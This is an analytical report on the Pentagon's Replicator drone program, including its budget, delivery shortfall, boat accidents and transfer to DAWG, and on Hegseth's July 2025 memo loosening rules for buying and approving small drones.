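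Reliable prices are scarce. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000 and compares it with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cheapest Ukrainian drones have a much shorter range and need a skilled pilot to steer them by video. But Kumar also thought American drones were too expensive, and wanted one-way attack drones that cost $10,000 to $50,000 instead of $150,000 to $200,000. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American drone boats can cost as much as a few million dollars each, while Ukraine's remote-controlled ones cost about $250,000.

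The Switchblade already worked when Replicator began. Ukrainian troops were using it in combat, so its maker was getting feedback from the war, but Kumar recalled that production was still in the single digits. The Pentagon's larger order gave the company a reason to expand.

### The $1 billion

In March 2024 Hicks publicly confirmed that Replicator's first phase would cost about $1 billion over two years. Getting the money took longer than she had planned because Congress did not pass a defense budget for fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, until March 2024.

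The Pentagon asked Congress for permission to move $300 million out of other 2023 accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hicks and Sherman write that Senate appropriators accepted the list of accounts that could spare money, canceled those funds and put them into the 2024 budget law. The law mentioned "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, which was less than the real total. The Pentagon and Congress had agreed not to publish the individual budget lines because they would have shown China what kinds of drones the US was buying.

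This partly answers Representative Mike Gallagher's worry that Replicator would take money from long-range missiles. Hicks later assured him that such a trade was never considered, and she and Sherman write that the money came from less important programs that were failing to spend their budgets. Outsiders cannot check where the money came from without the list of accounts.

The Pentagon requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress extended the previous year's spending instead of passing a regular defense budget. Such extensions largely keep money where it already is. A separate law in July 2025, less than two months before the deadline, included $500 million to prevent delays in delivering attritable autonomous systems. Hicks and Sherman think this matched their request.

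The $1 billion budget was large enough to buy "multiple thousands" of drones, but with little to spare if the second half arrived late. At $150,000 each, $1 billion would pay for about 6,700 drones and half of it for about 3,300, before counting the boats, software and unproven products that had to come out of the same budget. Kumar did not consider money the main constraint.

### Deliveries by August 2025

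The first Replicator systems reached troops in May 2024. That August, the Department of Defense fact sheet *Structuring Change to Last* (2024) described Replicator as "on track" to reach multiple thousands of systems by August 2025, and Hicks said the same in her last major speech, in January 2025. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides" toward that number, which suggests that it had not yet reached it.

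The best public evidence of Replicator's results comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed its first phase at DIU until about June 2025. He told the Brookings audience on 21 August that by the time he left, his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put "thousands more on contract", which were still coming off the assembly line. He called this a win and "sort of mission accomplished". The headline of Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, omits the "sort of".

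Hicks had promised to field the systems, and drones still being built cannot deter anyone, so by her standard the mission was not accomplished when Allen left. Allen applied a looser standard, in which Replicator had taken many units "from zero to one" by giving them their first modern drones. But he acknowledged that ground forces probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered.

The Congressional Research Service states that the Pentagon had fielded "only hundreds" of systems by summer 2025, which appears to contradict Allen's optimistic account. Responsible Statecraft and others have cited this as evidence that officials were exaggerating. The Service attributes the number to one former official and links to the Brookings event, so the critical account and Allen's rest on the same sentence from that official. He was describing the situation in June, not at the end of August.

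Other reporting supports a shortfall, although it is less independent than it looks. The Washington Times (2025), which also cited the Congressional Research Service, interviewed a dozen current and former officials and industry leaders and concluded that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline. In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, several current and former officials suggested a similar number. The Pentagon would not give the outlet a number and spoke only of a "successful transition" of proven systems to the troops. According to Asia Times, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Replicator had missed its target.

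Hicks and Sherman, who no longer had access to the figures, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether companies delivered enough by the end of August. They probably did not. If "hundreds" means at most 999 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, companies would have had to deliver more than a thousand systems in under three months, after delivering fewer than a thousand in the previous thirteen months. They may well have passed 2,000 later. The Pentagon has kept both the count and the exact target classified. Some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned the target.

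The same article gives several partly conflicting explanations for the shortfall. Some people in the industry blamed the normal buying process, which they thought was too slow to get from contract to delivery in the time available. Others blamed DIU for favoring newcomers whose products were still prototypes. Sources also mentioned natural disasters, such as the California wildfires, that may have disrupted some factories. One former official blamed the Trump administration for treating Replicator as a Biden project and giving it very low priority at first. Another said the services bought fewer drones during the change of administration, so DIU had to buy some itself to compensate.

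Most of these sources had a stake in the argument, and the article gives too little detail to rank the explanations. The complaint about prototypes has the most support, because Kumar had publicly described the same choice.

Some of the drones Replicator delivered were useful. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over in about 2024. Replicator supplied it with Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and after exercises the commander counted them among his most lethal weapons. He showed the drones to Hegseth in Poland, far from the Taiwan Strait, and soon afterwards, in May 2025, visited the Replicator office, where his staff spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

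### Unfinished drones and software that could not command a mix

The Wall Street Journal's investigation, as Responsible Statecraft quotes it, found that some of the systems chosen for Replicator were "unfinished or existed only as a concept". Others proved unreliable, or were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The quoted passages do not name the systems, so it is unclear from them whether these problems affected a few systems or a large part of the program.

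Hicks had anticipated a version of this criticism in August 2024, when she said that running approvals in parallel was not "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished. Concurrency has led to expensive repairs on fighter jets. Her description fits the Switchblade, a finished weapon in use in a war, but not a product that existed only as a concept when officials selected it.

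Hicks and Sherman's favorite precedent is the crash program that Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed through in 2007 to buy thousands of armored trucks that protected troops from roadside bombs. Congress's auditors later credited its success to overlapping production, testing and delivery, and to using only proven technology. Replicator moved with much of the same haste but could not rely entirely on proven technology.

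The software problem was probably more serious, because it affected drones that worked well by themselves. Drones from different companies often use different control programs and message formats. An operator who wants to send ten Altius drones and ten boats against the same ship needs another program to translate one order into instructions for each machine. That program also has to track every machine's position and keep working when jamming cuts some of them off. According to the Journal, the Pentagon struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them.

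Kumar largely confirmed this. She said "We're not there yet" about swarms of both identical and mixed drones, and added that the task becomes much harder with more than about 30 machines, which is far short of a goal of thousands. A commander who cannot direct drones together can still use them one at a time, but needs far more operators.

She also admitted that she had thought mainly about hardware in August 2023, when Hicks promised multiple thousands of drones, and said she wished she had considered software earlier. Her colleagues then found that the Pentagon's test results and other data on drones were scattered among many offices. Allen said it took about six months just to gather the data so that developers could use it.

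### The drone-boat accidents off California

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 exposed the software problems. Both involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a fast boat made by BlackSea Technologies that can carry 1,000 pounds of equipment or weapons. An operator can steer it remotely, or it can run autonomously.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a GARC during a Navy test when the GARC suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. The cause was "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

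In July, the Navy ran a separate test meant to show off its best autonomous boats. One boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its right side at high speed, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive identified the stationary boat by its appearance as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the boat that hit it as a GARC.

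An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both accidents. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside companies. This is the only detailed public explanation. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

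The explanation is plausible for both accidents. In June a person sent the wrong command, but a boat under tow should probably not have been able to act on it. In July the moving boat either did not detect the stationary one or did not receive an order in time to avoid it, and the public accounts do not show which.

Two people told Reuters that after the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies whose software controlled some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters did not report which company's software was running either boat in the crash, and the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused it.

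It is unclear whether the boats belonged to Replicator. The Pentagon has confirmed that Replicator included uncrewed boats but has not named the models, and the Navy was also buying GARCs under its own contracts, worth at least $160 million. But Reuters reported that DIU had acquired technology for the tests, and L3Harris was a Replicator contractor. The day after the Reuters story, Kumar described Replicator's campaign to test software for mixed groups of drones and said, "they're blowing up some boats. But that's what testing is". Nobody had reported an explosion, so she was presumably exaggerating the July collision or a similar mishap.

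The July test was therefore very likely part of Replicator's software work, even if the Navy had bought the boats separately. The June accident happened in a different test, so its connection to Replicator is weaker. If the Pentagon counts GARCs as Replicator systems, they could make up a large share of the hundreds delivered, because BlackSea had handed over more than 100 by August 2025.

The Navy office that buys drone boats was already in trouble when the accidents happened. The Navy had removed the office's admiral that spring after an investigation upheld a complaint against him, and four people told Reuters that the office was under review. In July Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg asked Navy officials whether some of their autonomous boats were worth the cost.

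### Whether skipped reviews caused the trouble

None of these accounts mentions officials skipping a required test or approval. Holding one call instead of sending three memos saves time and, at least in theory, preserves everyone's right to object, but an official may find it harder to say no on a call with the deputy secretary.

Weak vetting during selection better explains some of the missing drones. To meet a two-year deadline, officials deliberately chose products before knowing whether they would work. This made late deliveries more likely, but it didn't necessarily make the drones less safe, because an unfinished drone that stays in the factory can't hurt anyone.

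The boat accidents partly support Kumar's view of testing. The faults appeared in trials off California rather than in battle, and DIU responded by pausing a contract. But the GARC was already in full production, at dozens of boats a month. If the trials had revealed a fault in the boat itself, the Navy would have had to repair a large fleet. The outside software was less of a risk because programmers can replace it without rebuilding the boats. The GARC illustrates a concern raised by William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that often criticizes military spending. He told Responsible Statecraft that the real question was how to test new technology adequately before buying it in bulk.

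The Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of Replicator in July 2024. The Congressional Research Service suggests the review could show whether the chosen systems suit the Pacific's long distances and bad weather, but in January 2026 it still described the review as under way.

### The transfer to DAWG

The Pentagon broke up Replicator around the time of its deadline. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its second phase, on drone defenses, to a new task force. The first phase went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new part of US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon confirmed that transfer in a November statement to The Washington Times (2025) and said Marine Lieutenant General Francis Donovan would direct the group.

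The Wall Street Journal had named delays as one reason for the change. Other sources told The Washington Times that DIU was always going to hand Replicator over to someone. Some of them disliked the choice of Special Operations Command, a small, specialized community, because Replicator was supposed to change how all the services buy equipment. The Pentagon described Replicator as one of many past attempts to "go around the existing system", which Hegseth intended to replace.

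DAWG started with $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. That one-year request is more than 50 times the planned cost of Replicator's first phase.

The whole request is for research and development money, which the Pentagon can also use to buy equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a budget official on the Joint Staff, said the aim was to keep developing new versions rather than buy one design forever. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" whose staff were already testing drones and control software alongside the companies. Mixed groups of drones remain a central problem for DAWG, as they were for Replicator.

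DAWG probably could not spend so much well. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* argues that the group lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to commit such a sum within a year. It adds that DAWG would have up to five years to commit most of the money, which would ease the problem.

### What Congress has done about the $54.6 billion

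Only $1 billion of the request for DAWG is in the regular defense budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Hurst told reporters that reconciliation gives the Pentagon more time to commit the money and suits technology that changes quickly.

In 2025, Republicans used reconciliation to approve about $150 billion for defense. According to MeriTalk, they intended the money to last up to ten years, and some were annoyed when the Pentagon used all of it in a single fiscal year. This made it harder to win support for a second request. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators cast doubt on another defense reconciliation bill in June 2026.

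The House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the annual defense policy bill, also did not address the $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation, which includes DAWG's $53.6 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Senate committee did approve the president's regular defense request and added more than $1 billion for uncrewed vessels. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that its bill would also create a command for robotic warfare under a four-star general. These votes show support for drones, but a policy bill only authorizes spending. The money has to come from an appropriations or reconciliation law.

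By August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had released their versions, all but the Senate Appropriations Committee (Defense One, 2026). At the start of September, Congress had still not passed the policy bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Myers (2026) reported on 25 October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the start-up money for Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command also depended on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt.

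Hurst said in April that if Congress rejected reconciliation, the Pentagon would work out a new strategy with the White House and lawmakers. Without the reconciliation bill, DAWG would have at most the $1 billion in the regular request. The full $1 billion would still be more than four times its 2026 budget and about what Hicks had planned for two years.

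## What the July 2025 drone memo changed

Replicator's staff saved time by running approvals in parallel. In his memo of 10 July 2025, Hegseth removed some approvals for small drones, set deadlines for others and handed several more to officers in the field.

The memo consists of a one-page cover letter with the argument and a six-page attachment with the orders. The Pentagon marked the attachment as controlled information, a label for unclassified material it does not intend to publish, but Fox News obtained a copy. The marking lists the controlling office as DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut spending and regulation.

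The table compares the rules before and after the memo. Most of the "after" entries come directly from the Department of Defense text. The earlier rules come mainly from Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to 'unleash' use of small drones in new memo* and from DRONELIFE (2025), a trade publication. "Not stated" means Hegseth set a new time without giving the old one.

| Subject | Before | After | Kind of safeguard |
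| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance on Chinese drones and parts | Memos of 2021 and 2022, in places stricter than the law | Both memos rescinded; the laws remain | Purchasing and security |
| Buying small drones for tests and training | Field commanders could not buy independently | Colonels and Navy captains may buy | Purchasing and security |
| Authority to operate | Specialist cybersecurity officials | Colonels and Navy captains, for drones kept off Pentagon networks | Purchasing and security |
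| Blue List | DIU tested every drone; answers took months | Generals certify compliant American products; other cases get an answer in 14 days | Purchasing and security |
| Airworthiness and material release | Military departments' rules | Groups 1 and 2 exempt, "with few exceptions" | Testing and safety |
| Operator training | Joint minimum standards | Each military department decides | Safety and human control |
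| Requests to arm a drone | Not stated | Weapons boards answer within 30 days | Testing and safety |
| Battery certification | Not stated | Target of one week | Testing and safety |
| Software updates | Not stated | Within hours, after an automated security check and a commander's approval | Security and testing |
| Retraining of AI models | Not stated | Every night | Testing and safety |
| Lost or broken drones | Durable property | Consumable, like ammunition | Accounting |
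| Ratings of buying officials | Not stated | Speed, flexibility and responsiveness | Incentives |

Most of the changes concern purchasing, security and safety. Only the training rule directly concerns human control over the use of force, although the faster software updates could affect that control too.

### The two rescinded memos

Hegseth blamed the previous administration for the red tape, which is only partly fair. In May 2018, during Trump's first term, the deputy defense secretary suspended all buying and flying of off-the-shelf commercial drones, as a Department of Defense (2018) policy document records. Congress then wrote a narrower ban into the annual defense law that Trump signed in December 2019. Section 848 of that law, Congress' *Prohibition on Operation or Procurement of Foreign-Made Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, originally applied to one country, the People's Republic of China.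 It bars the Pentagon from buying or operating:

- drones made in China or by a Chinese company
- drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras or gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera)
- drones that use Chinese control software, networks or data storage

Motors and batteries are not on the list, so section 848 by itself does not exclude a drone that flies on Chinese ones.

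The Department of Defense's *Department Guidance on Procurement and Operation of DOD Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) explained how the military should apply this ban. Hicks signed the memo two years before she promised thousands of drones. It named the Chinese maker DJI as a threat but also said the guidance would let the military use commercial drones more freely.

The 2022 memo, dated 13 October, dealt with "exceptions to policy", the special permissions units needed for small commercial drones. According to Breaking Defense, it also covered when a unit could pay with a government purchase card. The next day the Pentagon announced a batch of vetted drones from eight companies that needed no exception (GovConWire, 2022), though units presumably still needed one for any other small commercial drone.

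Hegseth rescinded both memos. A military official told Breaking Defense that they made buying drones "overly restrictive and burdensome" and in some cases went beyond section 848. Congress had added more exceptions in 2023, and the Biden administration had not updated its memos to match. This is a reasonable argument for rewriting the guidance, though the official gave no example of a drone that the law allowed and the memos blocked.

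Hegseth justified the change by pointing to adversaries' drones, but the rules he scrapped were meant to keep Chinese drones out of American units. He left the ban on those drones in place and told buyers to favor American companies.

But he made the exceptions easier to use. Colonels may now buy the "absolute minimum quantities" of banned equipment for purposes such as research, testing and electronic warfare. Generals and admirals may buy it for a longer list of missions, including counterterrorism. All other exemptions and waivers under the 2023 law still need approval from Hegseth or his deputy. The memo describes the banned equipment as "untrustworthy" and forbids any setup that could let it exchange data with a foreign entity. The military has a sound reason to keep some of it, since soldiers learning to jam a Chinese drone need one to practice on.

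Hegseth lists training among the permitted purposes, but it is unclear what kind he means, and a colonel could take it to include ordinary flying practice. Section 848 supports a narrower reading, because its own exemption covers training against hostile drones and training for intelligence, electronic warfare and information warfare, but not drone training in general.

Outside the Pentagon, the rules on foreign drones became stricter. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it in the US, added foreign-made drones and many parts, including motors and batteries, to its list of unacceptable security risks. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Carves Out Blue UAS and ‘Buy American’ Drones* explains that the commission later exempted models on the Pentagon's Blue List through 2026. A place on the Blue List is therefore valuable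 even to companies that sell little to the military.

### What a colonel can now approve

Under the memo, colonels, Navy captains and their civilian equivalents may buy and test small drones and train with them. The drones can be laboratory prototypes, commercial products or airframes that soldiers have molded themselves, as long as they comply with the law. Officers of this rank may also grant the authority to operate, a security permission that specialists used to give.

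Hegseth described this as moving authority "from the bureaucracy to our warfighters". Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, mocked the phrase in his *July 2025 Letter* (Aboulafia, 2025) as "the delegation of authority to authorities". He has a point. An Army colonel typically commands a brigade of several thousand people and is not allowed to pass the new power further down, so a captain whose company needs 20 drones still has to ask.

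Colonels also cannot equip the whole force on their own. The first general, admiral or equivalent civilian above them must approve large purchases, and can do so only after testing.

The main security condition is that a colonel's drones stay off Pentagon networks. The drone, its controller and any screens may connect only to each other. In January 2026, the U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) went further by letting Army drones isolated in this way fly without an authority to operate. The guidance does not cover drones that collect intelligence. Before a drone connects to the Army's network, it needs an authority to operate and a separate authority to connect. The guidance also bans drones from Army networks if they have critical parts from covered foreign companies.

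The Army admits that buying networked small drones quickly and in bulk will require it "to assume more cybersecurity risk".

### The Blue List

Hegseth had several reasons to change the Blue List. Trump's executive order of 6 June, *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), had given the Pentagon 90 days to expand the list to cover, as far as practicable, every drone and critical part that complied with section 848, and required monthly updates. DIU had been testing every drone itself, so it could hardly have managed this alone. It had already asked on 2 June for outside companies to take over some of the testing.

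The memo sets out two ways to certify products. After testing, the first general or equivalent in the buyer's chain of command can certify American products that meet the law, using a checklist that DIU wrote and the deputy secretary must approve. Parts and drones from friendly countries, and unfamiliar American ones with complicated supply chains, go to a specialist agency. Hegseth named several, including DIU, the military departments and Special Operations Command. Each can certify a product without waiting for the others and must respond to a submission within 14 days.

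This removes a bottleneck, but it also gives a company several chances to get the same product approved, because the memo does not prevent it from going to a second agency after one has turned it down. The list is supposed to keep all earlier findings about a product, which would help the second agency learn of the refusal if it looked.

DIU handed the Blue UAS list to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's suppliers, on 3 December 2025, about a month before Hegseth's deadline. *DIU’s Blue UAS List To Transition to DCMA* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2025) gives mid-November totals of 39 drone systems and 165 components. Hegseth had promised to approve "hundreds of American products", and the list had reached that goal only if components count as products.

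The Blue List's new owner relies more on outside assessors, whom the drone makers hire and pay. According to *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026), a company sends in a checklist, an approved assessor examines the company and its product, and the agency decides based on the assessor's report. The agency is also supposed to check samples of listed products afterwards, which the memo calls "trust-but-verify".

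The 14-day limit probably covers only a small part of this process. A company first has to document where its parts came from, hire an assessor and wait for the report. The company in Kaneshiro's article applied in September 2025, and its program manager praised the staff for clearing up questions about parts within days. The agency's article does not give the date the company joined the list, so it does not show how long an application takes.

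Paying the assessors creates a conflict of interest, because an assessor known to be strict may lose customers. The main protection is sampling, and how well it works depends on how many drones the agency takes apart.

### Airworthiness, training and explosives

Under the memo, each military department decides its own requirements for airworthiness and material release, "exempting Group 1 and Group 2 UAS, with few exceptions". Hegseth did not list the exceptions, so the departments presumably choose them.

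The memo's next sentence orders the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to take small drones out of the joint training standards, but it does not include the phrase about exceptions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New DoD Policy*, an early analysis of the memo, mistakenly applied that phrase to training.

The chairman's staff then went further than Hegseth had asked. The military official who spoke to Breaking Defense in July said that revising the standards would avoid a gap in policy until new ones were ready. But on 28 August the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cancellation of CJCS Instruction 3255.01* (2025) abolished them for drones of every size, on the grounds that the instruction had served its purpose. This also removed the joint minimum for the crews of large drones such as the Reaper, whom the memo had not affected. Those crews still go through their own service's long training.

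It is hard to tell how much this lowered standards in practice. The old joint standards dated from 2009, with an update in 2011, long before small attack drones became common. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 11-502* (2025), issued in August, kept a formal evaluation for small drones and mainly changed the form. The basic requirement can also be very light. The Naval Postgraduate School's *sUAS Training* page lists a single four-hour online course. That is probably enough training to fly a camera drone around a campus, but not to hit a moving vehicle under jamming, so the standards that matter are those each service sets for combat units.

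Hegseth also reclassified small drones from durable property to "consumable commodities". Breaking Defense had reported in October 2024 that some soldiers hesitated to fly them because a gust of wind or a tree branch could lead to an investigation. An Army colonel told the outlet that his division already thought of its first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, as a type of ammunition. The reclassification is perhaps the most clearly useful change in the memo, since it removes no safety check and soldiers who are afraid to crash a drone will not learn to fly it well.

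A weapons board must respond to a request to arm a drone within 30 days, but it can refuse the request. Hegseth wrote that battery certifications "should" take a week, which is weaker than the "shall" he used for the boards.

### Updates within hours and retraining every night

The memo's most ambitious clauses concern software. Hegseth wanted front-line troops to be able to modify a drone within 24 hours, and he set out how. Units record data from each day's flights, and developers use it to retrain the drone's models overnight, for instance to recognize a vehicle under a new kind of camouflage. An automated check then looks for security problems, a commander approves the update, and the unit installs it within hours.

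The automated check in this cycle covers cybersecurity. Hegseth did not ask for a similar check that the retrained model still recognizes what it recognized the day before. Retraining can make a model lose some of that ability, and Wood and Hamilton pointed out that testing a new version can take longer than making it. The departments could add a performance check, and a careful developer would run one anyway, but the memo would let an update go out without one.

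The deadlines are also poorly matched. If a weapons board takes its full 30 days to review an armed drone, developers could retrain the drone's software 30 times in that period, and the board would approve a version no longer in use. Boards could avoid this by approving the fuze and charge separately from the software, so that only a change to the arming system would require a new review.

Nightly retraining also conflicts in practice with the security rules. Drones that colonels buy must stay off Pentagon networks, but retraining requires someone to copy each day's data off the drones and load the new software onto them. Troops would have to use storage devices or a separate network, and either could carry infected files.

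Finally, the memo says the officials who buy the drones are to be "rated by speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness", a list that omits safety, reliability and cost. The rule applies to contracting officers and program executives, not to the testers or weapons boards, who therefore have less reason to hurry. But a program executive who delays a delivery to fix a fault now risks a worse rating.

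### What Hegseth left alone

The bans in law remain, including those in later acts that extended section 848 beyond China. Operational testing also remains, though Hegseth wanted testers to speed up and standardize the safe arming of drones. Aviation rules around military bases still apply, but he told commanders to work with the Federal Aviation Administration to remove unnecessary restrictions on training ranges.

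Hegseth wrote very little about autonomy in the memo. Colonels may test only non-lethal small autonomous drones, and only in controlled environments and in coordination with the base commander. This does not authorize them to test an autonomous drone with a live warhead or to send an autonomous weapon into combat.

The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the legal review of weapons. Both remained in force, because a defense secretary's memo does not cancel a department-wide directive it doesn't mention. Hegseth told the military departments to change or delete policies that overregulated small drones, but this order covers only their internal policies that conflict with the memo.

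The omission still matters because the memo encourages drones with "swappable payloads and software packages". A unit could properly test an autonomous scouting drone, then later take a few minutes to replace its camera with an explosive charge. The drone might then be an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. A software update could have the same effect. Under the memo, a commander approves an update within hours, and may not realize that it has moved the drone into a different legal category. Hegseth could have dealt with this in one sentence requiring commanders to check.

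The memo does not repeat Hicks's assurance that a human would always be responsible for the use of force.

### The argument for urgency, without China

Hegseth argued for urgency by first citing Ukraine, where he said drones had caused most of that year's casualties. He claimed that "our adversaries collectively" make millions of cheap drones each year, and wrote that American units lacked the small lethal drones they needed. He concluded that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

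The memo set short deadlines. It required every squad to have expendable drones by the end of 2026. (Breaking Defense and others reported the deadline as the end of the fiscal year, three months earlier, but that date is not in the memo.) All major training events were to include drones by 2027, and the US was to achieve "small UAS domain dominance" by the end of that year.

Neither part of the memo names China, but its legal references to "covered" foreign countries and companies trace back to laws aimed mainly at China. Hegseth also gave Indo-Pacific units priority for both the squads' drones and new experimental formations. China is the Pentagon's main concern in that region, so the omission probably does not reflect a change in priorities.

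The statements around the memo follow the same pattern. In the video that accompanied it, Hegseth also referred to "our adversaries", according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*. The executive order refers to "foreign adversaries" without naming any. When DIU handed over the Blue List that December, its director for autonomy cited the war in Ukraine. Fox News described the memo as part of a push to "outpace Russia and China", but that wording was the outlet's own.

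The memo's reasoning therefore differs from Replicator's. Hicks proposed drones as an answer to Chinese ships, missiles and people. Hegseth argued that small drones had changed land warfare and that the US lacked them, which would be a problem in a war against almost anyone. His argument does not depend on PLA numbers, but it also leaves largely open whether such drones suit a war with China. Inside Unmanned Systems noted that short-range drones are not a natural fit for the Indo-Pacific, where American forces would mostly fight over very long distances. It suggested that they could still help marines on remote islands, ships near the coast and troops in South Korea.

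### How good the case for speed is

The strongest reason for the changes is that small drones become outdated quickly, as each side learns to jam the other's. Hegseth wrote of their "technological half-life" without giving a figure. If a drone lost half its military value every six months, one that arrived 18 months late would have an eighth of its value left, while one that arrived two months late would have about four fifths. At that rate, an approval process designed for aircraft that fly for 30 years could delay a drone until it had lost most of its value.

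Delay also causes harm that doesn't appear in official records. The military investigates when a drone explodes in a soldier's hands, but not when a unit loses people because its drones were held up for a battery certificate. Officials who hear only about the accidents will tend to be too cautious, so it is reasonable for a defense secretary to push for speed.

The argument is weaker for a country at peace. Ukrainian soldiers accept unreliable drones because they are already under attack. A rushed approval exposes American soldiers in training to immediate danger in return for being better prepared for a war that may not come. How much risk is worth taking depends on how soon one expects that war, and Hegseth gave no estimate.

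If drones go out of date within months, stockpiling them is wasteful, and the US should spend more on factories and practice. The memo partly addresses this by calling for small purchases every few months. But putting drones in every squad by a fixed date makes sense only if the squads keep getting new ones.

### Safety

An Army explosives specialist raised the most concrete objection. The Daily Beast, citing a May 2026 CBS News story, reports that a small drone's charge went off while Special Forces soldiers were troubleshooting it, leaving one with a concussion and minor cuts. The specialist suspected static electricity or a stray current from a badly secured switch inside the drone, and wrote that the Pentagon was in such a rush that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored".

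The warning deserves attention because it came from someone whose job is to investigate such accidents, but it is weak evidence against the memo in particular. The Daily Beast itself drew the connection to Hegseth's orders, and the passages it quotes do not show that anyone used the new rules to skip a check. Special Forces soldiers improvised weapons long before July 2025. A single accident, without a count of how many armed drones units were handling, is not enough to tell whether the accident rate has risen.

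Supporters can reply that weapons boards still have to approve explosive charges and that a small drone does less damage in a crash than a large one. The point about damage is true on average, but Groups 1 and 2 cover a wide range of weights and speeds. A 55-pound drone flying at 100 miles an hour hits with 110 times the energy of a 2-pound drone flying at 50. An exemption for drones under, say, 10 pounds would have been easier to defend.

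Hegseth has since applied similar reasoning to weapons that shoot drones down. In a memo of 2 October 2026, he ordered approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). Officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must send written reasons to the military's counter-drone task force. The services may not repeat a safety review of a system in the same configuration and use unless a significant change creates a new risk. A task force spokesperson said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

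This second memo is better drafted than the 2025 memo in one respect, because it states when a change requires a new review. But it requires officials to give written reasons only when they refuse. Written reasons are useful, but requiring them only for refusals will probably lead officials to refuse less often, even in some cases where refusing would be right.

### Cybersecurity

Colonels are not trained to judge whether a radio link is secure, and under the Army's guidance nobody has to judge it for a drone that does not connect to the Pentagon's networks. The argument for this exemption is that an enemy who breaks into such a drone cannot use it to reach those networks, so specialists can concentrate on the drones that do connect.

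That addresses the risk to networks, but not the risk to the drone itself. An enemy could still take control of an isolated drone by radio, or watch its video and work out where the operator is standing. This would do little harm in training but could get the operator killed in combat, so units need to find such weaknesses on the range first. Hegseth ordered the services to set up "red teams", groups that play the enemy, but their job under the memo is to develop tactics against drones, not to test the security of American ones.

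### Fragmented buying

If hundreds of colonels each choose which drones to buy, the military could end up with many types, each with its own batteries, spare parts and controllers. Hegseth added to this risk by exempting small drones from older military communications standards and from a NATO standard for drone control systems. (The memo gives the NATO standard's number as 4856, probably a typo for 4586.) Replicator had already shown how hard it is to command drones from different companies together.

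Hegseth would argue that variety is useful at first, because units can try several designs and the Pentagon can learn which ones work before generals place large orders. He also required that the military have full access to the drones' interfaces, so that programmers can write software to connect them. This defense is convincing for a colonel's batch of 30 quadcopters, but less so for the separate drone offices he told each service to set up to compete with one another.

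Hegseth changed his mind about part of this within a year. In June 2026 he appointed a single manager, who took authority away from the services, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*. The move doesn't prove that the earlier arrangement had failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the memo's support for competing offices.

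The experimental formations may have been short-lived too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Army had recently ordered a battalion that had specialized in drones for less than a year to become ordinary airborne infantry again, and that a bipartisan group of lawmakers had asked for the analysis behind the decision. It is not clear whether this battalion was one of the formations Hegseth had ordered.

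### Money

The memo came with no new money, which only Congress could have provided. Hegseth told the military departments to budget for testing and training and to find what money they could for 2025 and 2026. For everything else, he pointed to the investment methods in Trump's executive order, but these were a poor fit because the order's loans, guarantees and equity investments are for promoting exports of American civilian drones.

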